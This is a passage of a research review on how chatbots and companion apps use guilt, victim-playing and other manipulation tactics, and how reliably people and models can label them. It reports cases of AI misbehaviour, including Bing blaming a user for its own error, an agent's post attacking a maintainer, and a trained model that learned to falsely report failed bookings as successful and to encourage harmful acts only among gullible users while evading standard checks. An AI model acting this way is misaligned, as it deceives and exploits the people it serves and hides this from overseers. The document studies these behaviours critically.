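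"Please don't leave" calls for a response, while "Goodbye and take care" ends a conversation, so comparing them makes it hard to tell whether users are reacting to the neediness or just answering. A useful addition would be a reply that asks a harmless question, such as whether the user wants a reminder tomorrow. If that also produced about one more message, the neediness would have added nothing.

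The experiment was also unlikely to produce much guilt, because guilt is strongest between people who are close, and these participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. A follow-up with 1,160 people found no difference between those who had chatted for 5 minutes and those who had chatted for 15, but it tested only "one more thing", which depends on curiosity. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might well feel guilty about leaving it, but neither experiment tested this.

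### Guilt in political persuasion

A chatbot can also use guilt to change someone's mind about a matter unrelated to the chatbot. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) reports nine experiments on this by Google DeepMind researchers, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. With one group, the model was also instructed to use manipulative techniques. With the other, it was given only the goal and instructed not to deceive. A third group read arguments on cards.

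A model judge then searched the policy conversations for eight "cues": appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt those around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. None is shaming as such, although making people doubt their abilities comes close.

The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. Appeals to guilt were among the three most common kinds, along with appeals to fear and maligning an out-group.

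The figure for guilt probably includes some fair moral appeals, because the judge's definition of an appeal to fear required exaggeration or invention, but its definition of an appeal to guilt did not. The appeal only had to make someone feel that they had done wrong or caused harm, or would do so by failing to act. For example, a man who supports cutting a health programme may feel guilty when the model points out that sick people would lose their insurance, but the argument is relevant.

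Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, whereas maligning an out-group was correlated with more. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of tests they ran. The judge was also unreliable on difficult examples, agreeing with human labels only 57% of the time.

Guilt may put people off, as it seems to in advertisements. But the model may also use guilt when someone is already resisting. If a salesman mentions his hungry children only to customers who have said no, he will sell less often when he mentions them than when he doesn't, even if doing so persuades a few people who would otherwise have left.

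The result for maligning counts somewhat against this second explanation. If the model used more of every cue on stubborn people, maligning should also be associated with less change. The explanation could still be right if the model uses guilt and fear only after its arguments about the policy have failed.

Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated participants, instructing some to resist the model's advice and others to accept it. If the model appealed to guilt much more often with the resisters, that would support the second explanation. A better test would be to forbid the model to use guilt in a random half of its conversations with real people.

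The experiment did randomise the instruction to manipulate, so that comparison is more informative than the correlations. Among people who began on the other side of a policy question, about 49% changed sides after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, and 46% after talking to the model given only a goal. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Both models did better than the cards, after which 31% changed sides. The model instructed to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies, but this made little or no difference to how many people changed sides. Guilt could still have made people less likely to change sides while some other cue made them more likely to.

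CogManip's simulated users, by contrast, kept the least independent judgement in the conversations where emotional blackmail scored highest. Simulated users may be easier to blackmail than people, who can get annoyed and leave the conversation.

### When a chatbot says it is hurt

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that the second *Avatar* film was not out yet because the year was still 2022. When the user corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right. It complained that the user had been rude and had lost its trust, added "You have not been a good user", and suggested that the user apologize. Microsoft soon limited the length of Bing conversations.

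This looks like playing the victim, because the year was 2023 and the user had not wronged the chatbot by saying so. It also looks like reversing victim and offender, since the chatbot had made the mistake. We can say this without deciding whether Bing felt anything.

Usually the claim is harder to check. When a companion tells a user that it fears being alone, nobody has a test that could establish whether it feels fear. Its words are poor evidence either way, because a developer can train a chatbot to say it is lonely or to deny having feelings. Other parts of the message may be easier to check. The needy plea in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment begins with "I exist solely for you", which is false of a model that serves many people at once. The plea was also a fixed line that the software sent to everyone in the group, so it can't have expressed anything the model felt about a particular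 person leaving.

Ruth's case suggests that a claim can be true and still count as playing the victim, because she really was exhausted when she used her exhaustion to avoid the question about the car. Ok and colleagues' definition of victim signalling also allows the claim to be true or false.

In a February 2026 post attacking Scott Shambaugh, the AI agent MJ Rathbun presented itself as the victim of prejudice. It used a rejection to ask readers for sympathy and to make Shambaugh look like the aggressor. The rejection did happen, but "playing the victim" still describes the post reasonably well, whether or not the rejection hurt the agent.

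A false claim of suffering is also not enough to count as playing the victim. In the summer of 2025, users posted screenshots of Google's Gemini repeatedly calling itself a disgrace after failing at a programming task. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, attributed this to a looping bug and joked that Gemini was not having that bad a day. Even if he was right and there was no distress behind the words, the outburst blamed nobody else, asked for nothing and drew attention to the failure, so it has little in common with the tactic except the display of suffering.

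The claim's possible effect is therefore a better guide than its truth, and researchers can vary that effect. They could have some simulated users tell a companion that they are going to bed, and others that their phone is about to run out of power. Both groups are leaving, so a companion that simply expresses sadness at partings should do so equally often with both. If it talks about its pain mainly to the users going to bed, who could still change their minds, the talk depends on the chance of keeping them.

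## Whether the tactic labels can be applied reliably

A single reader can struggle to tell a companion app's guilt trip from a line in a story. Comparing chatbots also requires several readers, or a model used in their place, to give the same reply the same label. A full test of Simon's catalogue would need a questionnaire that covers all 18 tactics, or coders who apply all 18 to the same conversations. Psychologists have written questionnaires that cover parts of the catalogue, and computer scientists have had students apply a shortened version to film dialogue.

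### Questionnaires that cover parts of the list

Elizabeth Austin and colleagues published an emotional manipulation scale in 2007. Many of its items are about what people know how to do, such as shaming someone so that they won't repeat an act. Factor analysis produced three factors: emotional manipulation, poor emotional skills, and concealing one's feelings. Items about guilt, shame and embarrassment all belong to the emotional manipulation factor. This is only weak evidence against Simon's separation of guilt-tripping from shaming, because someone who knows how to do both may do only one.

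Austin and O'Donnell's Managing the Emotions of Others Scale (2013) has more items about what people do. Its 58 items form six factors: improving someone's mood, worsening it, concealing one's own feelings, putting on false displays of feeling, poor emotional skills, and diverting someone from a bad mood. The worsening factor includes using anger or criticism to get one's way, and the false-display factor includes sulking, flattery and making someone feel guilty. The Indirect Aggression Scales also group guilt-tripping with pretending to be hurt, so results from two questionnaires suggest that guilt-tripping and playing the victim are one habit. The diversion factor is largely unrelated to Simon's diversion, since it covers acts such as telling a joke to cheer up a friend.

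Christopher Murphy and Sharon Hoover's 1999 measure of emotional abuse in dating relationships has four factors. Denigration is close to shaming, and dominance and intimidation are close to Simon's threats and displays of anger. Hostile withdrawal is the silent treatment, which Simon leaves out of his catalogue because he classes it as passive aggression. The fourth factor, restrictive engulfment, includes jealousy, keeping a partner away from friends, and making the partner feel guilty about not spending enough time together. Guilt-tripping is therefore grouped with possessiveness here but with false displays in the other questionnaire, probably because Murphy and Hoover asked about guilt only over time spent together.

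None of these questionnaires tests denial, minimization or changing the subject to escape blame. Such items would be hard to write. People can report that they sulk, but to report that they deny things they have done, they would have to admit to having done them.

### Eleven labels for film dialogue

*MentalManip* covers more of Simon's list at once. Its researchers, at Dartmouth College, reduced the list to 11 labels and had people apply them to conversations between two film characters. Seven of Simon's tactics survive more or less unchanged: rationalization, playing the victim, playing the servant, shaming, intimidation, brandishing anger and feigning innocence. The other four labels merge or stretch his categories:

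- *Denial* also covers pretending to be confused.
- *Evasion* covers vague answers, irrelevant answers and refusing to pay attention, which Simon lists separately.
- *Accusation* means suggesting that the victim is at fault, selfish, uncaring or has too easy a life. It combines guilt-tripping with blaming or vilifying the victim.
- *Persuasion or seduction* includes charm and emotional appeals, but also "logical reasoning" that lowers someone's defences.

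Lying and minimization have no label. Coders could record a character who says he never hit anyone, but they had no obvious way to record one who says it was only a tap. The stretched labels also apply more easily to honest behaviour. For example, a woman who correctly tells her husband that he forgot to collect their son is suggesting that he is at fault, and a good argument may well lower someone's defences.

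The researchers took their search phrases from web pages about what manipulative people say. The final list of 175 phrases includes "I do not remember", "you are too sensitive" and "it is all in the past". The last two are typical of minimization, so the researchers searched for a tactic that the coders then couldn't name.

This way of choosing dialogues is partly circular. Suppose a web page says that manipulators claim not to remember things. The search then collects dialogues in which characters say "I do not remember", and coders who know the same popular advice may label those characters manipulative. The resulting dataset would seem to confirm the web page's claim. To test whether these characters manipulate people more often than characters who never use the phrase, coders would also need to label a random sample of film dialogue.

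More of the dialogues came through a second filter. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to flag manipulative conversations in the whole film corpus. They checked 1,378 of the flagged conversations and judged only 464 to be manipulative. They then trained a smaller model on these judgments and used it to select the conversations most likely to be manipulative from everything GPT-4 Turbo had flagged. A manipulative conversation that GPT-4 Turbo had missed could therefore enter the dataset only if it contained one of the stock phrases. This probably inflates GPT-4 Turbo's scores in the later tests, since the filter removed many of the cases that were hardest for it to detect.

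Seventeen college students labelled the dialogues, with three students labelling each one, and the researchers kept 4,000 after a quality review. The students' agreement on whether a dialogue contained any manipulation had a kappa of 0.596. Some students recognised the films, which may have helped them agree about who was lying. They also reported that long sessions made them see manipulation everywhere.

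The researchers didn't calculate kappa for the individual techniques. They gave a dialogue a technique label if at least two students had chosen that technique, and 53.9% of all 4,000 dialogues received one. Among the 2,915 dialogues on which all three students agreed about whether there was manipulation, 60.0% received one. Both percentages understate agreement because they include dialogues that had no manipulation to label. Without those dialogues, the percentages rise to 76.4% and 86.7%.

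But 86.7% is less impressive than it sounds. Each student could choose up to three of the 11 techniques. If all three students had picked two at random, the chance that at least two of them shared a technique would be

1 − (36/55 × 21/55) ≈ 0.75

If each student had picked one technique at random, agreement would have been about 0.26, so how good the actual agreement was depends on how many techniques the students usually picked. In 802 of the disputed dialogues, two students saw manipulation and the third didn't, and the two who saw it picked a technique in common in only about half of these dialogues.

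### How well models matched the coders

The first model scores are now mainly of historical interest. Given the definitions and a manipulative dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo found most of the cases that the students had labelled as playing the victim (recall 0.875), but only about one in 18 of its own uses of the label matched theirs (precision 0.056). For evasion, about one in five matched (precision 0.208).

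The scoring rules account for some of this. The students could choose only three techniques, while the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo set no limit. A technique that only one student chose didn't count, so the model could lose a point for agreeing with that student.

Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, ran the later GPT-4o on the same test and reported a precision of 0.15 for evasion and zero for playing the victim. But their figures can't all be right, because they give an overall recall of 0.62 when no label's recall is above 0.10, and numbers that small can't average 0.62. So it is unclear whether GPT-4o did better or worse than its predecessor.

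### Reality television and courtrooms

Film characters may not talk like real people, so Khanna and colleagues also built a dataset of 220 three-person conversations from transcripts of *Survivor*, a reality show whose contestants vote each other out. For each technique, they gave a language model a definition close to the one in *MentalManip* and told it to extract conversations that fitted. This replaces the circularity of the web phrases with another kind, because the model chose the examples by applying the definition.

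Five students then labelled each conversation, and kappa was 0.429 across the 11 techniques and "no manipulation". The final label was the one the most students chose. For each final label, the table shows the average number of students, out of five, who agreed.

| Final label | Average number agreeing, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| No manipulation | 3.02 |
| Brandishing anger | 2.77 |
| Persuasion or seduction | 2.60 |
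| Playing the servant | 2.50 |
| Playing the victim, intimidation | 2.30 each |
| Shaming | 2.22 |
| Evasion, rationalization | 2.00 each |
| Denial | 1.90 |
| Accusation | 1.80 |
| Feigning innocence | 1.78 |

An average below two means that some final labels rested on one student's opinion. Every row but the first covers only 9 to 12 conversations, so small differences mean little. But the labels near the bottom mostly depend on what happened before the conversation. A coder can see a contestant's anger in the transcript, but needs to know what the contestant did beforehand to tell whether he is feigning innocence.

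The students nevertheless said that evasion and feigning innocence were among the easier techniques to identify. Similarly, the more confident coders for *MentalManip* agreed with their colleagues no more often than the others did. With 17 coders this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to trust a label more when the coder is confident.

Agreement about manipulation techniques was low even for courtroom conversations, where lawyers spend much of their time establishing what happened. In *CLAIM*, Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,063 of these conversations, some from the US Supreme Court and some from television shows such as *Paternity Court*. On a sample of 100, kappa was 0.68 for whether there was manipulation and 0.59 for who was mainly responsible. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 for the technique. This measure corrects for chance much as kappa does and is unrelated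 to the Cronbach's alpha used for questionnaires. The four coders were the researchers themselves, so unfamiliarity with the definitions can't explain the low figure.

### Labelling chatbots

For *ChatbotManip* (2025), Contro, Deol and colleagues had people label chatbot conversations. They considered Simon's list but chose seven tactics from the philosopher Robert Noggle, because the public knows terms like "peer pressure" better than "rationalization" or "brandishing anger". GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote both sides of each conversation. The instructions named an outcome, such as selling a family a faster route through airport security, and usually told the chatbot which tactic to use. Otherwise, they asked it only to be persuasive or helpful.

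Seven people, who had first passed a test on the definitions, rated how far they agreed that the chatbot had used each tactic. They saw manipulation in 84% of the conversations with instructions to manipulate, 75% of the persuasive ones and 10% of the helpful ones. Three people rated each of 100 conversations, so that the researchers could measure agreement:

| Tactic | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC1 |
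|---|---|---|
| Any manipulation | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Gaslighting | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Negging | 0.17 | 0.50 |

AC1, Gwet's alternative to kappa, tends to be higher when a label is rare. For emotional blackmail, AC1 is far above alpha, so the label's rarity probably explains much of its low alpha. Guilt-tripping scores poorly on both measures, which suggests that people disagree about what it is.

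Negging means making someone feel bad about themselves and implying that they can feel better by complying. In one conversation written to illustrate negging, a chatbot promotes meeting software with the line "Why settle for mediocrity when you can lead with precision?" A coder might reasonably call this negging, guilt-tripping or an ordinary advertisement.

The coders recognised gaslighting in 92% of the conversations written to contain it, the best result for any tactic. But they also saw it in 56% of the conversations in which the chatbot had only been persuasive. Contro and colleagues define gaslighting as making someone doubt their own judgment and so rely more on the manipulator's advice. A doctor who talks a patient out of a bad diet does something very similar. The 92% may therefore be high partly because the definition fits most successful advice.

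Models from 2025 matched these coders fairly well on whether a conversation was manipulative. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 96% of the conversations that people considered manipulative, with a precision of 0.87. For guilt-tripping, recall was 0.64 and precision 0.58. A more capable model may not improve much on those figures, because no model can consistently agree with coders who disagree among themselves.

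People with more training have also found it hard to name tactics. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In most of the conversations, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as making the user more dependent on it. The researchers' list of 17 tactics, called PUPPET, includes guilt, flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. Two trained coders named the same tactic in 55.1% of 98 replies (alpha 0.47). They agreed more closely when they rated how far the chatbot had pursued its hidden goal in 17 whole conversations (alpha 0.80).

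Shen and colleagues also tested whether older detection methods could predict how much people's beliefs changed. Verdicts from the prompt used for *MentalManip* were almost uncorrelated with the size of the change (−.022). A poor detector would give this result even if manipulation did change beliefs. The comparison also combined people who moved towards the chatbot's goal with people who moved away from it. But people whose chatbot had a harmful goal had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

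In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tried to label the replies of a similar chatbot for tactics and hidden goals. Two of the researchers coded 100 replies, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.352 to 0.486. The labels from a language model given the same task barely matched theirs, with kappas from 0.010 to 0.106.

| Study | Material | Agreement that there was manipulation | Agreement about the tactic |
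|---|---|---|---|
| *MentalManip* | Films | 0.60 | No figure |
| Khanna and colleagues | Reality television | No separate figure | 0.43 |
| Sheshanarayana and colleagues | Courtrooms | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Contro and colleagues | Chatbot conversations written by models | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.59 |
| Shen and colleagues | People taking a chatbot's advice | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Smith and colleagues | Replies from a similar chatbot | No figure | 0.35 to 0.49 |

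The figures come from different measures and rules, so small differences between rows aren't meaningful. But in every study that reports agreement on both questions, people agreed more on whether there was manipulation than on which tactic it was.

### Why coders of farewells agreed

De Freitas and colleagues' coders agreed almost perfectly about how companion apps answer a goodbye. One possible reason is that the coders had devised the study and knew exactly what they meant by each category. Another is that they judged single replies, which take less interpretation than long conversations. But Smith and colleagues also coded single replies for their own study and agreed only moderately.

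The shared context probably matters more. Every reply in the farewell study followed a goodbye, so the coders always knew what an ordinary response would look like. They also had six categories of manipulation instead of 17, and most of the six cover something visible in the text, such as the chatbot saying it grabs the user's arm. By contrast, a coder can label a reply as feigned innocence only after deciding whether the speaker is guilty.

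The chatbots also differed. Smith and colleagues made their chatbot's manipulation subtle after people in an early trial saw through it, whereas companion apps may be more blatant. Researchers could test this by giving the farewell coders replies from the middle of chats with the same apps. If agreement fell sharply, much of the coders' agreement about farewells had depended on the goodbye.

Other codebooks could also use questions about what is visible in the text. For the reply to the user who asks why her expenses came out $180 too low, a researcher could ask coders whether it gives a cause, says that the chatbot doesn't know the cause, or does neither, instead of asking whether it is diversion. Coders should mostly agree, because the answer is in the text. The researcher could then compare how often different chatbots do neither, without first deciding why they do it.

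### What the codebooks kept, merged and dropped

The table approximately matches Simon's tactics to the nearest labels in five codebooks. A dash means no label is close. Akbulut and colleagues used eight cues to study manipulation by Gemini, and Yue and colleagues scored 15 strategies in simulated conversations.

| Simon's tactic | *MentalManip* | Contro and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues | Yue and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
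|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Denial | – | – | Doubling down | – |
| Selective inattention | Evasion | – | – | – | – |
| Rationalization | Rationalization | – | – | Doubling down, in part | – |
| Diversion | Evasion | – | – | – | – |
| Evasion | Evasion | – | – | Obfuscation | – |
| Lying | – | – | False promises | Fabrication, faking authority | – |
| Minimization | – | – | – | Obfuscation, in part | – |
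| Covert intimidation | Intimidation | Emotional blackmail, fear enhancement | Appeals to fear | Emotional blackmail | Fear or threat |
| Guilt-tripping | Accusation | Guilt-tripping | Appeals to guilt | Perhaps emotional blackmail | Guilt |
| Shaming | Shaming or belittlement | Negging | – | – | Shame spirals |
| Playing the victim | Playing the victim | – | – | – | Pity, in part |
| Vilifying the victim | Accusation | – | – | – | – |
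| Playing the servant | Playing the servant | – | – | – | – |
| Seduction | Persuasion or seduction | Reciprocity pressure, in part | – | Sycophancy | Flattery |
| Projecting the blame | Accusation | – | Maligning an out-group, in part | – | – |
| Feigning innocence | Feigning innocence | – | – | – | – |
| Feigning ignorance or confusion | Denial | – | – | Perhaps strategic sandbagging | – |
| Brandishing anger | Brandishing anger | – | – | – | – |

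Different lists can use similar names for different tactics. In the PUPPET list, "anger" means stirring up the user's anger at someone else, whereas Simon means putting on a show of one's own anger. PUPPET's "pity" usually involves a touching story about another person. It would count as playing the victim only if the chatbot told the story about itself.

The tactics that help someone get what they want appear in the most codebooks. Every codebook includes some form of threat or appeal to fear, and nearly all include guilt. Six tactics appear only in the film labels: selective inattention, diversion, vilifying the victim, playing the servant, feigning innocence and brandishing anger. Minimization remains only as part of obfuscation.

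Three of the four codebooks that researchers have used on chatbots have no label for what a chatbot does after someone catches it in a mistake. A researcher studying persuasion, who might tell a chatbot to sell an upgrade, has little need for one. But users who complain that a chatbot deflects or denies are usually describing this behavior.

The newer codebooks also add tactics that Simon doesn't list. Several include false urgency and social pressure, and Shen and colleagues add defaults, which present one option as the easy choice. Salespeople and website designers use all of these, so they suit a chatbot that recommends products. All four chatbot codebooks include some version of gaslighting, which would mostly come under denial in Simon's catalogue.

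### Showing the labels to users

Smith and colleagues' interface, DISARM, is meant to show people tactic labels during a conversation. It displays a warning after the chatbot's third reply. From then on, it puts a small tag under each manipulative reply to classify the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. A user who opens the reply sees the relevant words highlighted, with the name of the tactic and the hidden goal it may serve. The interface also shows a running count in a summary laid out like a nutrition label.

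Because labelling the text had proved so unreliable, the researchers took the labels from the chatbot itself. Before each reply, the chatbot had to write a plan that named at most one tactic and one hidden goal, and the interface displayed its contents. This method avoids disagreement between coders, but a planned tactic may not be recognisable in the finished reply. The method also requires access to the plan, which users of ordinary commercial chatbots wouldn't have.

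In the experiment, 488 Americans asked this chatbot for advice while it pushed them towards a harmful belief, for example that risky investments are generally worthwhile. Participants with the interface moved 78% less towards that belief than those without it. They also considered the advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical.

This is good evidence that the whole package protects people from a manipulative chatbot, at least for one conversation. It is weaker evidence for the tactic labels, because the same people also received a general warning and descriptions of the hidden goals, either of which might have made them suspicious on its own. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment couldn't show how the labels would affect trust in an honest one. Researchers could test both questions by giving some people the warning alone, giving others labels attached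 to replies at random, and running the same versions with a chatbot that has no hidden goal.

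## Whether a tactic needs an intention

Smith and colleagues could name their chatbot's tactics because they had told it to manipulate people and could read its plans. An ordinary user doesn't know whether anyone gave her chatbot such an order. If nobody did, there is a simple argument against using the labels at all:

1. A covert tactic is an act aimed at winning while hiding that aim.
2. A chatbot has no aim of winning.
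3. So no chatbot reply is a covert tactic.

The conclusion follows only if the aim has to be the chatbot's own. A forged letter has no aim, but it can still be part of a fraud because the forger intends to deceive. Someone who accepts both premises could therefore still call a chatbot's reply a tactic of the company that sells the chatbot.

### Aims, habits and careless influence

The first premise follows Simon, who thinks a tactic can become a reflex but is still aimed at winning. It also resembles a well-known definition in philosophy. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting their vulnerabilities.

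The philosopher Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because it is often open. He borrows an example from Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father Mike thinks the city is dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice feels guilty and cancels, though she may see exactly what he is doing. If manipulation had to be hidden, Mike's behavior would stop being manipulation once she noticed it. Klenk thinks this requirement would shift the burden from manipulators to their victims, who would have to become more alert.

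Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, would instead classify Janice's case as coercion, because they argue that influence is coercion if people know about it and don't consent to it. But they also cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, and Janice could still have gone to New York, so Klenk's description seems better. It also suits companion apps, since "Please don't leave, I need you!" is as open as anything Mike said.

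Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On his definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reason for it. The manipulator may plan carefully and still be careless in this sense. If a meditation app sends reminders only because they increase usage, the reminders are manipulative, even if the user has good reasons to meditate.

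This account no longer requires the influence to be hidden, but it still requires an aim, so a defender of the argument could rewrite the first premise and reach the same conclusion. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, goes further and allows a function to replace the aim. A thing's function, roughly, is the effect that explains why it is there. Suppose a shop owner lets software try different versions of a web page and keep whichever sells most. After many rounds, the page has a fake countdown clock. The owner never chose the clock and may not know about it, but it is there because it makes people buy.

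Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, suggests that a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because sound arguments win elections is still manipulating them. He can accept such cases because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, and he suspects that parents often have good reason to manipulate small children. This use of "manipulation" is coherent, but "guilt-tripping" and "playing the victim" are accusations, and few people would accuse somebody of either for giving a sound argument.

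One could also define a tactic by its effect, which is easier to measure than its aim. Shi and colleagues come close to this when they define engagement manipulation as patterns in a chatbot's output that steer users towards prolonged, repeated or unintended use. But defining tactics by effect would wrongly include a gripping story that keeps people up late, and would miss a guilt trip that fails.

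### Four parts of manipulation

The second premise, that a chatbot has no aim of winning, depends on what counts as an aim in a machine. Carroll and colleagues make this question easier to address by dividing manipulation into four parts.

| Part | What it means | Example in a companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour earns the system more reward in training | The developer rewards the model for long sessions, and pleading prolongs them |
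| Intent | We can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective | The model works out that this user gives in to pleas, and pleads |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | She doesn't know that the plea is there to keep her online |
| Harm | The influence leaves her worse off | She loses sleep |

A system can have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, for example because it never tried the behaviour during training. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a system that does something covert and harmful while trying out actions at random, but never does it consistently. They are reluctant to call this manipulation, even if training would reward the behaviour, which is a reason to include intent in the definition. However, researchers don't agree on how to measure intent.

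"Intent" here means much less than it does in court or in an everyday argument. Carroll and colleagues say they are making no claim about a machine's mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what they build. Under this definition, experiments could show the second premise to be false.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to manipulate people without being told to. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their test situations. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

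In one setting, a user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when told about the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The question about the weather is very close to diversion in Simon's sense, since it draws attention away from the chatbot's failure.

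Williams and colleagues then used another model to filter out training conversations that it classified as harmful. The chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. That is harder to detect, because a friend might also mention the weather as a reason not to book.

In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. The researchers made some of the users gullible and dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

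The incentive was small. As a simplified example, suppose the gullible 2% of users reward only encouragement and the other 98% reward only good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice pleases 98% of users, and one that encourages everyone pleases 2%. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it rewards pleases everyone. The extra two percentage points were enough for the model to learn this strategy in training. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

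The researchers designed the experiment's users to reward bad advice, so it can't show how common such people are. The main models were also small, although versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour. Evidence from real users came a few months later, in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the reward that had limited flattery. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so this is weaker evidence about the cause than a controlled experiment would be.

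The targeting by Williams and colleagues' model was systematic, so it wasn't an accident. But this doesn't prove that the model planned anything. A dog can learn, without a plan, to whine only at the guest who gives in.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, which it had not done in training. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it often justified deceiving the user for that supposed benefit. The researchers don't treat this as proof of intent, because the written reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the answer, just as a person's excuses may not reflect why they acted.

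*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) sets a higher standard for deception, which is one kind of manipulation. The agent must mislead someone with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. The booking assistant comes close to meeting this standard, because it told the user that the booking had succeeded when the error message was in the text it was responding to. Researchers could check whether it had registered the error by asking it, in a separate copy of the conversation, to write a fault report for an engineer.

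### The view that a chatbot plays a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give the best-known defence of the second premise. They point out that a language model continues text, so if the text opens by describing a helpful assistant, the model continues as that character would. A conversation can also lead the model to play another part, such as the rejected lover, because its training data contains many love triangles. The character may have wishes and plans, but on this view the model does not literally have any.

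They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it some questions and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, so it can't have settled on one at the start. A companion's plea may be similar. If the same goodbye gets "Please don't leave" on one attempt and "Sleep well" on the next, it would be odd to say that the companion had spent the whole evening wanting the user to stay.

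The role-play view still lets us distinguish kinds of false statement. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to lie to each buyer about the detail they don't know. A researcher who plays both buyers can expose the deception by comparing the answers. Shanahan and colleagues add that users who send real money to a fraudster's account would take little comfort in knowing that the chatbot was only playing a role.

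They were writing mainly about models before any training on human preferences, and they said it was unclear how well the metaphor would hold afterwards. In the case of Williams and colleagues' therapist, we can describe the model as playing a responsible adviser to one user and a bad influence to another, but we need the ratings to explain why each user met the character she did.

### "You're leaving already?"

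Suppose someone receives the words "You're leaving already?" from each of four sources:

- A friend had expected him to stay for dinner and is surprised.
- A company's software sends the line after every goodbye, because a manager found that it made sessions longer.
- A model produces it after training that rewarded longer sessions. Nobody wrote the line or asked for it.
- A model produces it because people often say it in the text it learned from. No one has rewarded it for keeping users.

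| Account | Friend | Company script | Model rewarded for longer sessions | Model copying farewells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: a hidden aim to win | Not a tactic | The company's tactic | A tactic only if the company or the model aims at the result | Not a tactic |
| Klenk: influence that is careless about reasons, with a function in place of an aim | Not a tactic | A tactic | A tactic | Not a tactic |
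| Carroll and colleagues: incentive and intent | No intent to influence him | Both, on the company's side | An incentive, with intent uncertain | Neither, as far as keeping him is concerned |
| Definition by effect | A tactic if he stays | A tactic if he stays | A tactic if he stays | A tactic if he stays |
| Role-play | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | At most a tactic of the character | At most a tactic of the character |

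The definition by effect gives the same answer in every column, and it would make the surprised friend a manipulator if her guest then stayed. The other accounts disagree mainly about the model rewarded for longer sessions. Klenk's answer seems the most useful here. The manager's script and the trained reply both exist because they keep people online, and a company shouldn't be able to escape the label of manipulation by using software to find the wording.

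Suppose the company behind the model that copies farewells tests five versions and keeps the one with the longest sessions, which happens to be the one that says "You're leaving already?" most often. The line then has a function, even though training never rewarded it. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk in systems that recommend posts or videos, where repeated retraining and adjustment can favour whatever raises profits.

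### Tests that could settle particular cases

A user can't tell from the line which of these sources it came from. Researchers could find out more by changing the circumstances and checking whether the behaviour changes too. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition that suggests this approach. Under that definition, an agent is roughly a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

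| What to change | If the pleas change too | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| The incentive: train one copy of a model for longer sessions and another for shorter ones | The reward helps to explain why the pleas are there | They probably come from imitation or earlier training |
| The system prompt: tell the finished model that the operator now wants short sessions | The model takes the operator's goal into account when it replies | The pleas are a habit, or the model ignored the instruction |
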